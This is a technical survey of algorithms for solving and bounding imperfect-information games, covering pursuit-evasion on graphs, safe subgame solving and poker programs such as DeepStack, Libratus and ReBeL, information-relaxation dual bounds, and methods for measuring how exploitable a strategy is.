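A pursuer who cannot see the evader has to act on a belief about where the evader is. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Horák and Bošanský, 2016) models this chase on a graph. Both players move at the same time, and the evader always knows where the pursuer is. With this assumption, the pursuer's guarantee holds against any real evader, however well informed. The pursuer receives $\gamma^t$ for a capture in round $t$, so the pursuer is the maximiser.

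Simultaneous moves matter even in small games. In one example, the pursuer picks one of three vertices at random and catches the evader with probability 1/3 in the first round. If that probability is the same in every round, the game's value $x$ solves $x = \gamma(\frac13 + \frac23 x)$, which gives 0.86 for $\gamma = 0.95$. If the evader could see each move before replying, the pursuer would never catch them.

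The chase is an example of a one-sided partially observable stochastic game. Such a game has states, simultaneous actions and random transitions like Shapley's, but the maximiser sees only their own actions and a signal after each stage. The minimiser sees everything. Suppose the maximiser has belief $b$, plays $a$ and receives signal $o$, and the minimiser plays $a'$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a' \mid s)$. The new belief is

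$$b'(s') \;\propto\; \sum_{s,a'} b(s)\, \pi(a' \mid s)\, T(o, s' \mid s, a, a'),$$

where $T$ gives the probability of the signal and the next state.

The value is convex in the belief. The evader knows the true state and can plan a best response to any fixed pursuer strategy for each state separately. The strategy therefore guarantees the pursuer some payoff $\alpha(s)$ in each state $s$, and $\sum_s b(s)\alpha(s)$ on average, which is linear in $b$. The value is the highest of these linear functions over all pursuer strategies, so it is convex. In the thief's game the informed player was the maximiser, so the value was concave. In both cases, free information about the state never hurts the uninformed player.

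For example, suppose an evader is locked in one of two rooms and the pursuer searches one room per round, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Searching room 1 first yields 0.9 if the evader is there and 0.81 otherwise. The other order swaps these numbers. A pursuer who is sure where the evader is can get 0.9, but one who considers the rooms equally likely can expect only 0.855.

### Tightening two bounds

Ordinary value iteration would have to update the value at infinitely many beliefs. *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, by Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, gives an algorithm that updates it only at beliefs that matter for the starting position. The algorithm keeps a lower bound, which is the maximum of a finite list of linear functions, and an upper bound, which interpolates between a finite list of points. The initial lower bound is the value the pursuer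 gets by moving at random, and the initial upper bound is the value of the game in which the pursuer can see the evader.

In the locked rooms, a pursuer who searches at random gets 0.818, which is the initial lower bound, and one who can see gets 0.9, the initial upper bound. The algorithm starts at the even belief, where the gap is 0.082, and simulates a round of play. If the first search fails, the pursuer knows the evader is in the other room. Solving one stage at that belief raises the lower bound there from 0.818 to 0.9. The algorithm then returns to the even belief and solves one stage there, which brings both bounds to $0.9\,(\frac12 + \frac12 \times 0.9) = 0.855$.

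When the evader can move, each update is a game in which the evader's mixed strategy also determines the pursuer's next belief. One linear programme solves this game, because each later value is multiplied by the probability of the signal that leads to it. This cancels the division in Bayes's rule, which would otherwise make the problem non-linear.

During the simulation, the evader plays its best strategy against the lower bound and the pursuer plays its best strategy against the upper bound. The algorithm then moves to the belief that contributes most to the remaining gap. It tolerates larger gaps later in the game, where discounting makes them matter less. The evader could still keep the algorithm from finishing by steering to a slightly different belief each time. Horák and colleagues therefore require each update to be accurate enough that the gap is also acceptable at every belief within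 a fixed distance. Only finitely many beliefs can be at least that far apart, so the algorithm stops with a guaranteed bound on the gap.

With payoffs scaled to a range of 100 and a target gap of 1, the program solved a search game with 4,656 states in 27 minutes. The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. The same game with one defender fewer had only 964 states but took three and a half hours, because the defenders were harder to coordinate. A game in which two pursuers hunt an unseen evader took nine seconds on a three-by-three grid and three and a half hours on a grid with three rows and six columns. A later version solved the seven-column game in just under three hours, but with eight columns and 3,171 states the gap was still 1.245 after ten hours. When each side can see the other, value iteration easily handles thousands of states.

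*Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* extended the method to undiscounted games that last until the imperfectly informed player reaches a target. Extending it to games in which neither player sees everything is harder. As Bošanský explains, each player then needs beliefs about the state, about the other's beliefs, and so on without end. Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022), in *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, avoid this regress by working with an equivalent visible game, and give the first algorithm of this type that reaches any desired accuracy in finite time.

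*ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025) instead updates the value at a sample of such summaries. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) fixes one player's strategy, computes what that strategy guarantees against a best response, and uses the result to improve the strategy. Each step takes less work, and the method keeps only one linear function at a time, whereas value iteration keeps a growing set.

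### Pursuit with a secret target

In continuous time, hidden information usually concerns a player's goal. Pierre Cardaliaguet proved in 2007 that, if Isaacs's condition holds, a differential game has a value when one player knows which of $I$ payoffs applies and the other has only a belief about it. Both players can still see the vehicles' positions. Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues turned this theory into an algorithm in *A Scalable Solver for 2p0s Differential Games with One-Sided Payoff Information* (2025).

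Here the informed player is the minimiser, so the value is convex in the other player's belief. At each short time step, the algorithm first computes $U(p)$, the value if the informed player reveals nothing during that step, and then replaces it with the largest convex function that is nowhere above it. At any belief, this convex function is a weighted average of $U$ at no more than $I$ beliefs, so the informed player never needs to mix more than $I$ actions. With two possible targets, the informed player needs at most two directions of travel, although infinitely many are available. The uninformed player needs at most $I+1$ actions, which the algorithm finds by solving a dual game.

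Methods such as CFR need a finite list of actions and take more computation as the list grows. *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2025) compares such methods with a new one on a homing game that Gerald Hexner solved by formula in 1979. One player tries to approach a secret target while keeping the other away from it. CFR+ and two other methods became slower as the number of discrete actions per player rose from 16 to 144, while the new method's computation did not depend on that number. In a four-step version of the game, the new method came much closer to the known solution than a neural version of CFR did.

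In the homing game, the informed player hides the target until a critical time and then heads for it. In Aumann and Maschler's repeated game, by contrast, an optimal player can release all the information at the first stage. In a moving game, how much the player loses by revealing information depends on the time and the positions. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (2026) uses the structure of games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs to compute the informed player's strategy faster.

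These methods assume that the uninformed player knows the list of possible targets and can interpret each move correctly. The optimisation at each step is also neither convex nor concave, so a solver may stop at a poor solution.

### Why part of a poker game cannot be solved alone

In poker both players hide information, but the betting and the shared cards are public. A two-player hold'em situation can therefore be described by the public information and two lists of probabilities, one for each player's 1,326 possible pairs of cards. Bošanský notes that this is why a program has to value together all the hands that the players consider possible, and cannot value a single deal as a chess program values a position.

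A program could now try to solve the rest of the hand from the current public situation, taking the players' beliefs as given. This is unsafe in general, as Kuhn poker shows. In the equilibria where the first player bluffs, the second player's belief after a bet makes calling and folding equally good when they hold the queen. Solving the situation after a bet in isolation may therefore produce the strategy "always fold" for the queen.

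But the belief was based on the first player's old strategy, which the first player can change. If the second player always folds a queen, the first player can bet every jack and check every king, winning an average of 1/9 of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18.

Safe subgame solving prevents this by limiting what the opponent can gain. Under the original strategy, in which the queen calls a third of the time, a first player who bets gets −1 on average with the jack and 7/6 with the king. The new strategy must not give either hand a higher average. If the queen calls with probability $d$, betting the jack is worth $(-1-3d)/2$, so keeping this at or below −1 requires $d \ge 1/3$. Betting the king is worth $(2+d)/2$, so keeping this at or below 7/6 requires $d \le 1/3$. Together the two limits force $d = 1/3$, which restores the equilibrium.

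Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling showed in 2014 how to impose such limits in any game of this kind. At the start of the part to be solved, the solver lets the opponent, with each possible hand, either take the payoff that the original strategy allowed or play on. If playing on is no better than that payoff for any hand, the new strategy as a whole is no more exploitable than the original. The rest of the strategy is unchanged, so the opponent could have earned at least as much against the original as against the new one.

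When the original strategy is only approximate, the solver can often do better than the limits require. In 2016, Matej Moravčík and colleagues proposed maximizing the smallest improvement across all hands. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm added in 2017 that the limits can be looser for hands the opponent has already misplayed. If an earlier mistake with a certain hand cost the opponent half a chip, the program can safely give part of it back.

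### DeepStack, Libratus and ReBeL

DeepStack, which Moravčík, Bowling and colleagues published in 2017, re-solves its situation before every action and never computes a strategy for the whole game. It looks a few actions ahead, then uses neural networks to estimate the value of every hand for any pair of beliefs. This reduces each problem to about ten million decision points, which a single graphics card solved in under five seconds. The researchers trained the networks before play, using the solutions to 10 million random situations with four shared cards and a million with three.

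Between decisions, DeepStack stores only the probabilities of its own hands and a limit on what the opponent can earn with each hand. These limits stay valid however the opponent plays, so DeepStack does not need the opponent's strategy and avoids Laraki and Sorin's difficulty.

Libratus, by Brown and Sandholm, started from a complete strategy instead. Before play, it used CFR with sampling to solve a simplified version of the game with about $10^{12}$ decision points. This took millions of processor hours on a supercomputer. Libratus followed the resulting strategy in the first two betting rounds. From the third round, it re-solved the rest of the hand in more detail and with safety limits, and did so again after every bet by the opponent.

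Solving afresh also let Libratus respond to unexpected bets. Earlier programs rounded any bet missing from their simplified game to a similar one, and players could profit from the difference. Libratus included the exact bet in the new problem. Overnight, the supercomputer extended the original strategy to include the bet sizes that opponents had used most and the strategy had covered least well.

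ReBeL, which Brown, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues published in 2020, learned its value function by playing against itself. It treats the public situation and both players' beliefs as the state of a visible game. At each state it uses CFR to solve a few actions ahead, with its current value network estimating the values beyond that point. The result becomes a training example for the network, and play continues from one of the states reached. This training uses much less poker knowledge than either predecessor did. To be hard to exploit, ReBeL stops CFR at a random iteration during play and uses that iteration's strategy. An opponent who does not know when it stopped faces CFR's average strategy, which is close to equilibrium if the network is accurate.

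The table gives the programs' results against people, in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). All matches used stacks of 200 big blinds.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Win rate (mbb) | Standard error (mbb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 492 | less than 123 |
| Libratus, 2017 | 4 specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em | 120,000 | 147 | 39 |
| ReBeL, 2020 | Dong Kim | 7,500 | 165 | 69 |

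DeepStack's researchers also estimated its win rate with a method that removes much of the luck of the cards, and got 486 mbb, more than 20 standard errors above zero. Only 11 of the 33 players finished the requested 3,000 hands. DeepStack's adjusted win rate against these 11 was 394 mbb, and its lead was statistically significant against ten of them.

The three win rates can't be used to rank the programs, because the opponents differed. Libratus faced stronger players, who shared a prize of \$200,000 according to their results and compared notes every evening. Two years earlier, four professionals had beaten Claudico, a program from the same university, by 92 mbb per hand over 80,000 hands. Results also varied widely within Libratus's match, in which each professional played 30,000 hands. Jason Les lost 293 mbb per hand, while Dong Kim, the only one of the four to play ReBeL later, lost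 29.

In matches between programs, ReBeL beat Slumbot, a strong public program, by 45 mbb with a standard error of 5. In 2020 another research group rebuilt DeepStack from its published description, and this version lost to Slumbot. The group's improved program, Supremus, beat Slumbot by a wide margin, so the quality of the networks matters as well as the method. Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8, an earlier program from the same laboratory, by 63 mbb when it solved during play, but lost by 8 mbb, which is within the margin of error, when it did not.

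### Programs that followed

*Student of Games* combined this kind of search with the methods of chess programs. It expands its search tree towards promising moves while CFR updates the strategy on that tree. The same algorithm learned chess, Go, no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game about hunting a mostly hidden fugitive. It beat Slumbot by 7 ± 3 mbb but remained weaker than the best specialised programs in chess and Go.

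All these methods list every hand that each player might hold. That is impossible in Stratego, where each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and there are about $10^{66}$ pairs of arrangements. In 2022, DeepMind's DeepNash therefore learned the game without search. It trained by self-play with a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy, which keeps the players' strategies from cycling. Each time training converged, the resulting strategy became the new reference. DeepNash won 84% of 50 ranked games on an online platform, which placed it third among the platform's players.

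In 2025, Samuel Sokota and colleagues improved on this considerably with Ataraxos. Their program also trained by self-play, but added search during play. A network generates plausible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, so the search works with a sample from the belief instead of the full list of possible arrangements. Against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one. Training cost a few thousand dollars, compared with millions for earlier attempts.

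The result also raised the question of whether hidden information needs special learning algorithms. Policy-gradient methods, the general-purpose alternative, make an action more likely when its outcome was better than expected, and usually add a bonus for randomness. In simple self-play they can cycle, so researchers had built neural versions of CFR, fictitious play and the double-oracle method. In 2025, Max Rudolph, Sokota and colleagues compared the two approaches in thousands of training runs on games small enough for exploitability to be computed exactly. The specialised methods did not outperform policy gradients with a suitable amount of randomness.

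This evidence is stronger than a match record because each strategy was tested against its best response. But the games were variants of tic-tac-toe, Hex and liar's dice with hidden moves or dice, all far smaller than hold'em. The study compared ways of training a network and did not test whether search during play becomes unnecessary. In both Ataraxos and Libratus, search improved on the trained strategy.

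### Whether no-limit hold'em has been solved

Nobody had solved two-player no-limit hold'em as of December 2026. Programs beat the best human players, but nobody had published a strategy for the full game with stacks of 200 big blinds and proved that its exploitability is small. Cepheus did this for limit hold'em by storing a complete strategy, but the no-limit game has far too many information sets for that. A solution would need a compact strategy and a way to bound its losses without visiting every situation. Safe subgame solving guarantees that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the old one, apart from errors in the solver and the networks, but it does not supply that bound because nobody knows how exploitable the old one is.

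Researchers have nearly solved the game when stacks are too short for much betting. In 2007 Peter Bro Miltersen and Troels Bjerre Sørensen studied the end of a tournament with 8,000 chips in play and blinds of 300 and 600. They computed a strategy that either folds or bets everything before any shared cards appear. Against an opponent who may make any legal bet, it guarantees a probability of winning the tournament within 1.4 percentage points of the best possible.

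## How to bound the value of a game too large to solve

Even when nobody can solve a game, it may be possible to trap its value between two numbers. Let $u(x,y)$ be the maximiser's expected payoff, and suppose that a program has produced a strategy $\hat x$ for the maximiser and a strategy $\hat y$ for the minimiser. Then

$$\min_y u(\hat x, y) \;\le\; v \;\le\; \max_x u(x, \hat y).$$

The left side is what $\hat x$ earns against its best response, and the right side is what the best response to $\hat y$ earns. If the two sides are close, both strategies are nearly optimal, regardless of how the program found them. In the two-stage game solved earlier, the maximiser's half-and-half mixture guarantees 5, and the best response to the minimiser's mixture $(0.6, 0.4)$ earns 5.6, so the value lies between 5 and 5.6.

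In a large game, even a best response may be too hard to compute. Any other response earns at most as much as the best one, so its payoff can lie on either side of the game's value. Suppose an analyst overlooks the second row and takes the first row as the best response to $(0.6, 0.4)$. The first row earns 4.4, which is below the game's value of 5. To get an upper bound on the value, the analyst needs a number that is certain to be at least as high as the best response's payoff.

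### Letting the responder see the future

One way to get such a bound is to give the responder information that a real player would not have, and penalize its use. Brown, Smith and Sun (2010) developed this method for general one-player problems in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*. L. C. G. Rogers had independently proposed a version for Markov decision processes in 2007. Both grew out of earlier work on American options, which are contracts that the holder may exercise at any time before they expire. Haugh and Wang applied the method to zero-sum games.

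Once the minimiser's strategy is fixed, the maximiser faces a one-player problem with random events. Let $w$ be a complete list of those events, and let $r(a,w)$ be the total payoff if the maximiser takes the sequence of actions $a$. An information relaxation lets the maximiser see some or all of $w$ in advance. If the maximiser sees all of it, nothing is random, so a computer can draw many lists $w$, find the best sequence of actions for each, and average the payoffs. This average is at least the best response's payoff, but it is often far too high.

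A penalty $z(a,w)$ reduces the advantage. It is valid if its expected value is zero or negative for every strategy $\pi$ that does not use the future. For every such strategy,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(\pi)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(\pi) - z(\pi)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \big\{ r(a,w) - z(a,w) \big\}\Big].$$

The first inequality holds because the expected penalty is not positive, and the second because, for each $w$, the maximum covers every sequence of actions that $\pi$ could choose. This result, called weak duality, shows that the right-hand side is at least the best response's payoff, and so at least the value of the game. For a lower bound, we fix the maximiser's strategy, let the minimiser see the future, add the penalty to the cost and take the minimum.

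### Penalties from a rough guess

Any function $h$ of the state yields a valid penalty. At stage $t$, charge the difference between $h$ at the state that play actually reaches and the average of $h$ over the states it might have reached:

$$z_t = h(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[h(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big].$$

The penalty averages zero at every stage for a player who does not know the future, so it gives a valid bound even if $h$ is a very poor guess at the value. The quality of $h$ affects only how tight the bound is.

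To see how, set $h = 0$ at the end of the game, write $g(s_t,a_t)$ for the expected payoff of a stage, and add up the penalised payoffs. The sum is

$$h(s_0) + \sum_t \Big[\, g(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\big[h(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big] - h(s_t) \Big].$$

Suppose $h$ is the best response's true value function. Then, by the one-player version of the Shapley equation, no bracket is positive, and each is zero if the responder takes the best actions. The maximum is therefore exactly $h(s_0)$ on every simulated path, so foresight gives the responder no advantage and one path is enough to compute the bound. Some valid penalty thus always makes the bound exact, a property called strong duality.

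In practice $h$ is an approximation, since anyone who knew the true function would not need the bound. If $h$ is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, each stage except the last adds at most $2\varepsilon$ to the bound. Brown and Smith (2022), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, a review with the same title as the 2010 paper, report that $h(s_0)$ is already an upper bound if $h$ is high enough that no bracket is ever positive. In that case, the simulation can only improve the bound.

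### The two-stage game again

Haugh and Wang tested the method on the two-stage game, with the minimiser playing $(0.6, 0.4)$ at the first stage and optimally at the second. State 2 is then worth 10 and state 3 is worth −10. As rough guesses of these values, they took $h = 8$ for state 2 and $h = -8$ for state 3, the payoffs if both players always chose their first option.

Play moves to state 2 if a random number $w$ between 0 and 1 is below the transition probability for the chosen row and column, and to state 3 otherwise. The responder sees $w$ but not the minimiser's column. The average payoff at the first stage is 1.6 for the first row and 6.8 for the second. The average of $h$ afterwards is 2.24 for the first row and −0.96 for the second.

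| $w$ | Row 1, no penalty | Row 2, no penalty | Row 1, with penalty | Row 2, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | 11.6 | 16.8 | 5.84 | 7.84 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 11.6 | 4.8 | 5.84 | 5.44 |
| 0.5 to 0.55 | 11.6 | −3.2 | 5.84 | 3.84 |
| 0.55 to 0.7 | 3.6 | −3.2 | 4.24 | 3.84 |
| above 0.7 | −8.4 | −3.2 | 1.84 | 3.84 |

Averaging the better row in each line over $w$ gives 8.04 without the penalty and 5.80 with it. Haugh and Wang's simulation of 10,000 draws gave 5.82, with a standard error of 0.02. With the ideal penalty, $h = \pm 10$, the first row is worth 4.4 and the second 5.6 for every $w$, so the bound is exactly 5.6.

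The bound also depends on how the analyst represents chance. If the analyst instead compares $w$ with the transition probabilities averaged over the minimiser's columns, 0.64 and 0.44, the responder learns more about future transitions from $w$, and the same guess gives a bound of 6.00. Brown and Smith note that different formulations of the same problem can lead to different bounds.

### The waste-inspection game

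Their larger example is the waste-inspection game, which lasts until the inspector detects the manufacturer's dumping on two successive nights. The ten sites lie at equal distances along a line. Both players know where the other went the night before and whether the inspector detected the dumping. If they choose the same site, the probability of detection is

$$0.95 - \frac{2 d_M + d_I}{60},$$

where $d_M$ and $d_I$ are the numbers of sites that the manufacturer and the inspector have moved since the previous night. Besides the end of the game there are 110 states.

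The length of the game depends on the players' choices, so it is not obvious how to draw a path of chance events in advance. Haugh and Wang draw it from a reference process that ignores the players and jumps from any state to each of the other 110 states, including the end of the game, with equal probability. They correct for this by multiplying later payoffs by the ratio of each jump's true probability to its reference probability. Suppose the inspector picks sites uniformly and the path jumps to a state in which the manufacturer dumped at site 4 and the inspector visited site 7. The ratio is 11 if the manufacturer chooses site 4, because the true probability is then 1/10, and zero if the manufacturer chooses any other site.

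When both players choose sites uniformly at random, the bounds on the value are 128.8 and 365.5 nights. A manufacturer who alternates between the two end sites survives for 365.2 nights on average against a uniform inspector. An inspector who always goes to the previous night's dumping site ends the game in 128.8 nights on average against a uniform manufacturer. These best responses almost exactly achieve the bounds, so the interval is wide because uniform play is poor for both sides, not because the method is loose.

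Haugh and Wang then improved both strategies with naive policy iteration, the method of Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak, and used the payoffs of the current pair of strategies as $h$. After two rounds the bounds were very close together. This method can cycle in other games, but the bounds are valid whether or not it converges, so they can certify the strategies it produces.

### Limits of the method, and later work

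Both examples were small enough to solve exactly, so they show that the method works but not that it scales. For every simulated path, the computer must solve the responder's problem exactly or overestimate its optimal value. Fixing the path removes the randomness from that problem, but it can still have a huge number of states. Computing the penalty also requires averaging $h$ over the possible next states. Brown and colleagues proved that replacing this average with an unbiased estimate from further simulation keeps the bound valid, though looser.

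Haugh and Wang point to games with hidden information as a harder case, because the responder's state is then a belief. In Kuhn poker, for example, the first player loses at least 1/18 of a chip per hand on average against the second player's equilibrium strategy. A first player who could see the other card would win 1/3 per hand, partly by betting the jack only against the queen, so the bound without a penalty is 1/3. The ideal penalty would bring the bound back to −1/18, but computing it requires knowing the responder's value at every belief.

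The analyst can choose how much to reveal, and this choice matters more when information is hidden. Brown and colleagues showed that, with penalties built from the same $h$, revealing less never loosens the bound, though it usually makes the responder's problem harder. In one of their examples, a shop must order stock without knowing the distribution of demand. An exact solution would take about $10^{12}$ separate optimisations, since every sequence of past sales leads to a different belief. If the shop learns the current distribution but not the demand itself, it no longer has to track beliefs and the problem becomes easy.

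David Brown and Haugh obtained tight bounds for the ordinary queue with several classes of customer. They put a Lagrange multiplier on the limit on the server's time, which splits the problem into a separate one for each class and so provides a good $h$. That split may be impossible if a hostile nature chooses the arrival rates, because the rates for one class can then depend on the lengths of all the queues.

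Most later work has been on one-player problems. Brown and Smith's review lists dozens of applications, from gas storage to vaccine stocks, but only two are in game theory, one of them Haugh and Wang's. Whether the bound is useful often depends on the penalty. For the gas-storage problem, the bound with a penalty was usually within a few percent of what the proposed strategy earned, while the bound without one was sometimes more than twice as high. In a portfolio problem with trading costs of 0.5%, the best strategy found returned 6.57% a year and the bound was 6.70%. Ignoring the costs gives a bound of 7.25%.

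Vijay Desai, Vivek Farias and Ciamac Moallemi automated the choice of $h$ in 2012 for problems of choosing when to stop. They write $h$ as a weighted sum of fixed functions and choose the weights that make the bound lowest. For any sequence of actions the penalised payoff is linear in the weights, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a poor local minimum. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017) applies such bounds to a search tree of future moves, where they can rule out branches that an optimal strategy would never enter. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) uses them to improve the estimates in Q-learning.

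In continuous time, *Duality methods in stochastic optimal control* (2026) proves that an exact dual bound exists even when the player's choices affect the amount of randomness. For games with hidden information, Kartik and Nayyar (2019), in *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, split what each player knows into a common part and a private part and work backwards on the common part. Under certain conditions, this gives the value of the game if it has one, and otherwise bounds on its upper and lower values.

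### Exact best responses in limit hold'em

Poker researchers usually fix a strategy and measure how much an opponent can win from it. In limit hold'em they can compute this amount exactly. The obvious calculation visits all $9.17 \times 10^{17}$ states, which would take ten years at three billion states per second. Johanson and colleagues cut the time to about a day on 72 processors.

Their program handles all of a player's possible hands together, so it looks up the opponent's strategy once per public situation instead of once for each of the responder's hands. They estimate that this made it about 110 times faster. At the end of a game, it sorts the possible hands by strength and keeps running totals of the weaker and stronger ones, which avoids comparing every pair. Treating deals that differ only in their suits as the same made the tree 21.5 times smaller. The remaining work splits into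 24,570 independent parts that take about four and a half minutes each.

They then measured seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table also gives each program's result against Rockhopper, the winner. All figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb).

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean, first version | −3 | 135 |
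| Hyperborean, second version | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Four programs came within 9 mbb of the winner, yet their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399 mbb. The winner was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean. Exact measurement also revealed a form of overfitting. As the solver ran longer on a simplified game, the strategy's exploitability in that game kept falling, but its exploitability in the full game fell at first and then slowly rose.

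### Local best response

No-limit hold'em is too large for this calculation. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a substitute that takes little computation, called local best response. It needs access to the strategy under test. After each of the opponent's actions, it uses Bayes's rule to update the probability of every hand the opponent might hold. It then picks the action with the highest expected value, assuming that, unless the opponent folds at once, both players will only check or call until the end of the hand.

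Local best response is a legal way to play, so it cannot win more on average than a true best response, and its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. This bound can be well below the true value. Against a program that always calls, the true best response waits until all the cards are out and then bets everything whenever it is more likely to win than lose. With stacks of 200 big blinds, this earns 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response earns only 34 because it bets everything as soon as its chance of winning exceeds one half, and later cards can reduce that chance. Forcing it to wait until the last two rounds to bet raises its winnings to 49.

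The leading programs in the 2016 competition finished within 24 mbb per hand of each other. Lisý and Bowling could test two of them, and local best response won at least 3,300 mbb per hand from each. It won even more from two older programs. By comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand. Of the four programs tested, Act1 lost the least to local best response, although it had lost to Slumbot in the competition.

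*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes these losses to translation, the rounding of unexpected bets to ones in the program's simplified game. But Lisý and Bowling found that grouping similar hands together caused larger losses. When they restricted local best response to bets in the two older programs' simplified games, so that no rounding took place, it still won more than 4,700 mbb. Rounding can also cause large losses. Another program distinguished every hand but included only a few bet sizes, and it lost 2,403 mbb when local best response could use other sizes.

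This program also shows that a good result against local best response doesn't prove a strategy is hard to exploit. When both sides were limited to the program's few bet sizes, local best response lost to it by 536 mbb per hand, but a full best response would have won 90 mbb per hand.

### Trained opponents, and what match results leave out

A learned best response replaces the poker-specific rule with training. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a set of tools for testing no-limit programs, offers both methods. In *Approximate exploitability*, the trained opponent combines a neural network with search and can sample the hidden cards from the correct probability distribution. In Leduc poker, a tabular version recovered over 99% of the true best response's winnings against a random player, and the network version recovered 86%. In a simplified no-limit hold'em, the trained opponent recovered 99% against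 a random player, compared with 65% for local best response. Against a player who always calls, the trained opponent recovered 69% and local best response recovered 99%, because local best response assumes its opponent will always call. The larger of the two results is always the better bound.

The researchers also trained their own version of the chess program AlphaZero, then trained an opponent to beat it. The opponent beat an early version but not later ones, probably because it never won a game against them from which it could learn. The finished program was still far from perfect, since it could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. In Go, the trained opponent found a way to beat a program that had won every game against two established Go programs. It steered the game to a nearly full board, where the program passed too early and lost under the computer's scoring rules,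 although most human players would have counted the position as a win for the program.

A match shows only how a strategy does against one opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against one who chooses at random, but would lose every game to one who always chooses paper. In Leduc poker, a nearly exact equilibrium strategy from CFR+ won 0.72 chips per hand against a weak program trained by a standard learning method. That was about 30% of what a best response would have won, so even this heavy defeat understated the program's weakness. The victories of DeepStack, Libratus and ReBeL over human players therefore show that those players could not find or use whatever weaknesses the programs had, but put no upper bound on what a best response would win.
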